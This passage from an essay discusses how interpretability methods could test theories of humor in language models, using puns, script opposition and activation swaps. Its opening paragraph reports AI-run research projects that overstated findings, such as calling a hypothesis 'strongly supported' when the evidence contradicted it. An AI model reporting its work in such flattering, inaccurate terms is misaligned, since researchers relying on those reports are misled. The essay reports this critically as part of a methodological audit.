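The 90% figure includes failures as minor as a missing software package, and the agent failed a project on an item if any one of the agent's three runs did, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten findings were false. Other problems were more serious. One AI-run project concluded that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit it had identified retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, on how models recognise questions they cannot answer, removing the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

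One of the open questions, about sarcasm, resembles the problem of jokes. The instructions told the AI agent to identify a "precise circuit" for recognising sarcasm and to focus on how the model "resolves conflict between literal content and intended meaning". Nobody knew whether such a circuit existed, or whether models recognise sarcasm by resolving a conflict. An agent or a person with these instructions is likely to report a circuit whether or not there is one. But in the replication of the modular addition work, the answer was already known, so an error would be easy to spot.

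A team that wants to study puns could use this difference by first running its entire procedure on modular addition. If the procedure fails to recover the known circuit, the team has no reason to trust what it finds for jokes. The team should publish its predictions for each swap before the experiment and accept "no circuit found" as a result. The most common coherence failure in the audit was omitting any measure of statistical uncertainty, which was also the simplest failure to avoid.

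### Confirming an old theory

Even if the swaps confirmed script opposition in several models, the finding would not meet Yudkowsky's 2006 criterion, because Raskin published the theory in 1985. Benign violation theory and *Inside Jokes* appeared after 2006, but both draw on older ideas. Kao's combination of ambiguity and distinctiveness, which appeared in 2013, has the best claim to novelty, although its formulas are much older.

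Part of the problem is that researchers who start from a theory can confirm or reject only what somebody has already thought of. Geiger and colleagues recommend taking candidate algorithms from linguistics and cognitive science. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in causal abstraction the researcher supplies the algorithm and then tests it, or trains a network to follow it. However, researchers who start without a theory may not recognise what they find.

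Researchers can use the theories as a baseline to help with this dilemma. Suppose an algorithm based on script opposition correctly predicts the result of 70% of the swaps. In the other 30%, the model does something the theory does not describe. Some of these cases may fit another theory, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) develops a way to combine several algorithms when no single one is accurate enough. If every combination still failed to predict the results for the same kinds of joke in several models, researchers would know where to look for a new mechanism.

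A stronger candidate would be a variable that researchers found without using the theories and that predicted human ratings better than the theories do. The researchers could look for whatever most affects the model's own funniness ratings, without deciding in advance what it means, and then test it on jokes not used in the search.

The baseline has to be demanding. De Ponte's four metrics would be too easy to beat because they failed to predict ratings at all. Kao's distinctiveness is a better baseline because it had some success predicting which puns people find funnier. Human disagreement also limits how well any variable can predict ratings. In *HumorGen* (2026), three evaluators compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on only 31.7% of them. If each evaluator had to choose one joke from every pair, all three would agree on 25% by chance. The experiment would therefore have to average ratings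 over many people, preferably from more than one audience.

Even if the variable predicts ratings better than the theories do, it might only reflect a preference for certain topics, such as donkeys, or for rare words. To count as a new mechanism, it would have to predict ratings when topic and word frequency are held constant, and changing it would have to change the model's rating. Researchers would also need to explain what it measures, since Attardo's doubt about black boxes applies to a single unexplained direction too. A good test would be whether a programmer could calculate the variable from their description alone.

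A new mechanism might also be found in the search for the second script, the step that takes a listener from an absent doctor to a lover. *THInC* (2024), which presents a system for detecting humor, reports only one attempt to do this kind of work with ontologies (structured maps of concepts and their relations), and it proved intractable in practice. Symbolic AI thus had the idea of opposed scripts but no workable way to find the right pair among everything a listener knows. Language models can evidently find that pair for many jokes. An explanation of how they do so might describe a new mechanism even if the scripts they find are exactly the ones Raskin's theory predicts.

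Researchers could study the search with the same kind of swap. They could write a version of the joke in which the doctor's wife is neither young nor pretty and doesn't whisper, restore these details one at a time, and record when activations related to an affair first appear. If each detail strengthens those activations a little, the search may be a sum of ordinary associations, which would be a known mechanism. If the activations appear only when the details occur together with the invitation to come in, researchers would have to explain what combines them.

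### Jokes, rhymes and sums

Arithmetic is much easier than humor to study with interpretability. Every sum has one right answer, mathematics supplies candidate algorithms, and researchers can check whether their explanation accounts for everything the network does. But older AI could already add. Rhyme is nearly as easy to check, using a pronunciation dictionary, and studying it has already produced good evidence that models plan. But a rhyme needs only one suitable word, so studying rhyme reveals little about how a model combines two meanings.

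Jokes have no known algorithm or agreed measure of success, and a model may have memorised them. They are still useful because several theories make conflicting predictions about them, and because small changes can spoil a pun while leaving most of the sentence intact. Yudkowsky also names inventing jokes among the things that older methods could not do. These points favor using puns to test understanding and arithmetic to check the tools. Ratings of funniness should have a smaller role until researchers can predict them better.

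A result about puns might not extend to other jokes. Loakman and colleagues describe the humor of puns as mostly self-contained, unlike the humor of topical jokes. A circuit that links two meanings of "battery" might play no role in understanding the joke about Tide and teenage snacks.

Some researchers have gone further and called humor "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could master it only by having general, human-level intelligence. According to the preface to the 2025 workshop proceedings edited by Hempelmann and colleagues, this is why humor has been a potential test case for such intelligence. Attardo made the claim in print in 2001. In his keynote abstract he calls it an idea "to which I shamefully contributed", and in the slides for the talk, *How many stochastic parrots does it take to change a lightbulb?* (2025), he describes it as a guess that took almost 30 years to be proven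 wrong. He reasons that systems that were obviously not generally intelligent could already handle significant aspects of humor.

Defenders of the claim could reply that a model can handle some aspects of humor without mastering it. The models that matched a card player's choice less often than a simple popularity rule had clearly not mastered it. But interpretability researchers would benefit if Attardo's retraction is right, because they may be able to isolate the operations behind a pun if there are only a few. They could not explain the iPhone joke without explaining the whole model if understanding a pun required all of its intelligence. However, explaining only a few operations would be a less impressive success, because it would leave most of what language models can do unexplained.
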